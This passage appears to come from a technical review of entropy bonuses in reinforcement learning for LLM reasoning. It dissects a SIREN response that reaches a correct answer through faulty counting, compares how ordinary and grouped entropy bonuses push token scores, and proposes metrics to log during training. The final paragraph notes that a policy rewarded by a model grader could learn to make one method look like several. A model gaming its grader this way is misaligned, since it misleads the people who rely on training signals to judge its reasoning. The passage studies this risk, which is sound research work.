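Jiang and colleagues print one SIREN response next to one from Dr.GRPO and present the SIREN response as an example of structured reasoning and step-by-step verification. In the problem, Bob lists every finite set of positive integers whose largest element belongs to $A$, a set of positive integers. His list has 2,024 sets, and the task is to find the sum of the elements of $A$.

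For each element $a$, there are $2^{a-1}$ sets whose largest element is $a$, because each smaller number is either in or out. Writing 2,024 as a sum of powers of two gives $A = \{11, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 4\}$, whose elements sum to 55.

SIREN's response reaches 55 by a different and faulty route:

1. It counts $2^{a-1} - 1$ sets for each element, leaving out the set that contains only $a$. No choice of $A$ gives 2,024 under this formula.
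2. It therefore looks for powers of two that add up to 2,024 plus the number of elements, and tries 2,025, as if $A$ had one element. The powers it finds correspond to eight.
3. It converts the power $2^3$ into the element 3 instead of 4, which gives the set $\{11, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 3, 1\}$.
4. It checks this set and gets 2,017 instead of 2,024. Even that figure is wrong, since its own sum comes to 2,013.
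5. It tries one more set, which also fails, then declares that the first set must be correct and answers 55.

The answer is right only because 3 and 1 add up to the missing 4. Dr.GRPO's response makes the same counting error, repeatedly states that it needs a smaller set, and answers 66. It is 1,043 tokens long, compared with 1,987 for SIREN's.

Most sentences in SIREN's response are readable, as a restriction to likely tokens should ensure, but the argument as a whole does not hold together. Because the final answer is correct, an answer checker would still give the response full reward, and in training GRPO would then reinforce every token, including those that dismiss the failed check. The example shows that a response can have readable sentences and a correct answer without coherent reasoning. However, one hand-picked response can't show how often this happens, and the counting error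 is not specific to SIREN.

### Entropy among equivalent words

A restricted bonus can also rise without the policy producing any new ideas. Suppose a policy always writes "So" before drawing a conclusion, and training spreads the probability equally over "So", "Thus" and "Hence". The entropy at that position rises from zero to 1.1 nats. All three words are in the nucleus and fit the context, but the argument continues as before. An equal choice between "So", "But" and "Suppose" would earn the same bonus, although those words can take the argument in different directions.

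The chain rule that separated head from tail also separates ideas from wording. Put tokens that continue the argument in the same way into one group $g$, with total probability $P_g$. Then

$$H = \underbrace{-\sum_g P_g \ln P_g}_{\text{between groups}} + \underbrace{\sum_g P_g H_g}_{\text{within groups}},$$

where $H_g$ is the entropy within the group after rescaling. Only the first part reflects a choice of direction.

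Within-group entropy can even grow at the expense of between-group entropy. For example, a policy might choose between drawing a conclusion, with "So" (0.30), "Thus" (0.15) or "Hence" (0.15), and considering a special case, with "Suppose" (0.40). Token entropy is 1.30 nats, of which 0.67 comes from the choice between the two directions. The table compares how an ordinary bonus and a bonus on between-group entropy alone push each token's score.

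| Token | Probability | Pull of the ordinary bonus | Pull of the grouped bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| So | 0.30 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Thus | 0.15 | +0.09 | −0.02 |
| Hence | 0.15 | +0.09 | −0.02 |
| Suppose | 0.40 | −0.15 | +0.10 |

The ordinary bonus most strongly lowers the probability of "Suppose", the only word that starts a different argument. If nothing opposed it, the bonus would bring each word to 25%, raising token entropy to 1.39 nats but lowering the entropy between directions to 0.56 nats. The grouped bonus would instead move the two directions towards 50% each.

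The reward counteracts an even split of probability between tokens only where one option works better than another, as at a real decision point. Extra entropy therefore builds up most easily where the choice of token has the least effect on the reward.

An entropy target does not prevent this either. Suppose SIREN's mask selects two positions, one where the policy chooses evenly between two strategies (0.69 nats) and one where it chooses between wordings (0.41 nats). The average entropy is 0.55 nats. If the policy then settles on one strategy and spreads its wording evenly over three synonyms, the entropies become 0 and 1.10, and the average is still 0.55. SIREN's controller would not detect that the policy had stopped exploring at the more important position.

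Shen suggests grouping similar actions when computing the entropy, or removing redundant ones, and leaves both to future work. Computing entropy over groups is simple, but the groups are hard to define. A fixed list of synonyms would fail because a word's role depends on context. For example, "so" can introduce a conclusion or intensify an adjective. Some choices also become visible only after the first token, since "Let n be even" and "Let us check" both begin with "Let".

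Shen also mentions defining entropy over internal representations of states or actions instead of tokens. A program could append each token in the nucleus to the text in turn, run the policy one step further, and group the tokens whose next-token distributions are similar. The extra compute would be manageable if the program did this only at a sample of high-entropy positions, but nobody has shown that such groups match differences in reasoning.

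### Formatting tokens and stock phrases

Cao and colleagues encountered a related problem when using entropy to decide where to sample alternatives. TreeAdv, which adds no entropy bonus, starts several responses to a question and branches them at high-entropy positions, so the branches share their earlier text. Each token receives the average advantage of all the responses that contain it, so different parts of a response receive different credit.

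At some high-entropy positions, the alternatives differed only in layout. Cao and colleagues therefore keep a list of tokens at which TreeAdv never branches, however high the entropy: whitespace, brackets, braces and LaTeX control symbols. They explain that branching there rarely produces alternatives with a different meaning. A nucleus would not exclude these tokens, because a line break and a space can both be very likely.

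They did not report a run without the list, so its effect on accuracy is unknown. They also tested a version that branched at full stops followed by line breaks instead of at high-entropy positions, and late in training its accuracy improved less. Entropy therefore seems useful for choosing where to branch, though it needs some filtering.

TreeAdv's threshold also favours positions with many options. It begins at 1.4 nats and falls to 1.0 during training. An even choice among four tokens has an entropy of 1.39 nats, just below the starting threshold, and a choice between two never exceeds 0.69. At the final threshold, a position where "So", "Thus" and "Hence" are equally likely would qualify for branching, but one where two proof strategies are equally likely would not.

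An entropy bonus would need a slightly different filter from TreeAdv's, which checks the token written at a position. That check is reasonable for choosing where to branch. But if a policy is equally likely to write a line break or "Suppose", a bonus with this check would apply only when the policy writes "Suppose". Treating all layout tokens as one group would avoid this. The bonus would still cover the choice between layout and "Suppose", but not the choice between different kinds of spacing.

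High-entropy positions can also become more alike as training goes on. In *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined a DAPO run on Qwen3-8B-Base with clip-higher and no entropy bonus. Entropy rose sharply between steps 10 and 80 and stayed high and unstable after step 100, while accuracy levelled off.

Wu, Huang and colleagues compared the high-entropy tokens at steps 20, 80 and 200. The early ones were varied and included "wait" and "perhaps", which often introduce doubts or second thoughts. By step 80, "so" and "let" dominated. They conclude that the policy increasingly relied on rigid templates instead of exploring alternatives.

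In the same run, responses with negative advantages contributed most of the entropy growth. Lowering the probability of a failed response makes other tokens more likely, whether or not they lead to a better argument. The proposed remedy replaces the group's mean reward with a quantile, so that the update uses only the successes on hard questions and only the failures on easy ones. Single-answer accuracy rose with this change, and pass@16 stayed comparable.

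The change in vocabulary is good evidence that a policy can have high entropy while using narrower wording, but weaker evidence that its reasoning narrowed. "Let" can introduce many different substitutions, and a policy may write "wait" less often because it makes fewer mistakes. Finding out whether the policy had stopped trying different methods would require reading its solutions. HEAL, the low-data method that compares whole sequences of entropies, has the same limitation despite its gains in physics and code, because two responses can have similar entropy patterns for different reasons.

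### What to log in a long run

The measures in the table cover leakage, repetition and the variety of the reasoning. Those marked as proposals follow from the mathematics above but have not been tested as warning signs for a restricted bonus.

| Quantity | Reason to log it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Probability outside the starting model's nucleus | Detects a move towards tokens that were originally implausible | Proposal |
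| Full entropy minus top-20 entropy | Detects leakage that truncated entropy leaves out | Proposal |
| Share of positions above a fixed entropy cutoff | Separates a few uncertain decisions from uncertainty everywhere | Proposal as a training curve; Jiang and colleagues used heat maps of sample texts |
| Response length | Detects wandering or looping text | Used by Shen and by Cao and colleagues |
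| Repeated text | Detects loops that perplexity can miss | Cao and colleagues used a wait count; a general repetition rate is a proposal |
| Distinct methods among correct solutions | Tests whether the reasoning varies | Proposal |
| pass@k | Tests whether variety leads to more solved problems | Used by Jiang and colleagues during training |

The program should take these measurements at the training temperature and without truncating the distribution. Otherwise, the sampling settings will hide the leak that the first two measures are meant to detect.

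The first measure uses a frozen copy of the starting model to compute the nucleus at each position in a sample of the policy's responses. The measure is the total probability that the current policy gives to tokens outside that nucleus. The starting model may have up to 5% outside a 0.95 nucleus, so the change over time matters more than the level. Learning a useful step will also raise this figure, so an increase is more worrying when accuracy is flat or falling.

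The gap between full and top-20 entropy can be computed without a second model. It is also easier to interpret than entropy, because it depends mainly on how much probability has leaked into the tail and very little on how uncertain the policy is among its likely tokens. If the leak is spread evenly over the tail, a 1% leak produces a gap of about 0.17 nats, both in the three-token example and at a position with a single right answer. A 5% leak produces a gap of about 0.75 nats in the three-token example. The gap should be measured against a fixed number of top tokens, because a nucleus can grow to include the leak, which shrinks the gap.

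The entropy cutoff also has to stay the same across batches. If the program recalculates the 80th percentile for every batch, about a fifth of the positions will always exceed it, even after entropy explodes. For Qwen3-8B, the cutoff could start at the 0.672 nats that Wang and colleagues found, but other models need their own values. A rising share of positions above the cutoff suggests that uncertainty is spreading along the text, while a falling share with the same mean entropy suggests that a few positions now account for more of the uncertainty.

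One simple measure of repetition is the share of 20-token sequences in a response that have already appeared earlier in it. Some repetition is normal in mathematics, where a solution may copy a long formula from line to line, so the rate should be compared with those of the starting model and a run without an entropy bonus. Response length should be compared in the same way, because a longer response may contain more reasoning or repeat the same reasoning.

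Counting solution methods is the most direct test of whether extra entropy is useful, but it also requires the most work. For a fixed set of problems, people or a separate model would group the policy's correct solutions by their main idea. If 16 correct solutions use three methods 8, 4 and 4 times, the exponential of the entropy of those shares gives 2.8 effective methods. Counts of 14, 1 and 1 give 1.6. Changes in wording alone, such as replacing "So" with "Thus", would not affect either figure. The grader should also check the reasoning in each solution, or it might count SIREN's faulty derivation of 55 as a new method.

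This count of methods complements pass@k. If pass@k rises but the number of methods does not, the policy may be applying the same methods more reliably or guessing a wider range of answers. If the number of methods rises but pass@k does not, the new methods may work only on problems the policy could already solve. If truncated entropy rises but pass@k and the number of methods do not, the added entropy most likely comes from variation in wording or layout.

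A few hundred responses at each checkpoint should be enough for the automatic measures, and methods could be counted less often. If a model does the grading, people should check some of its groupings. Its score should not be used in the reward, because the policy could learn to make one method look like several.
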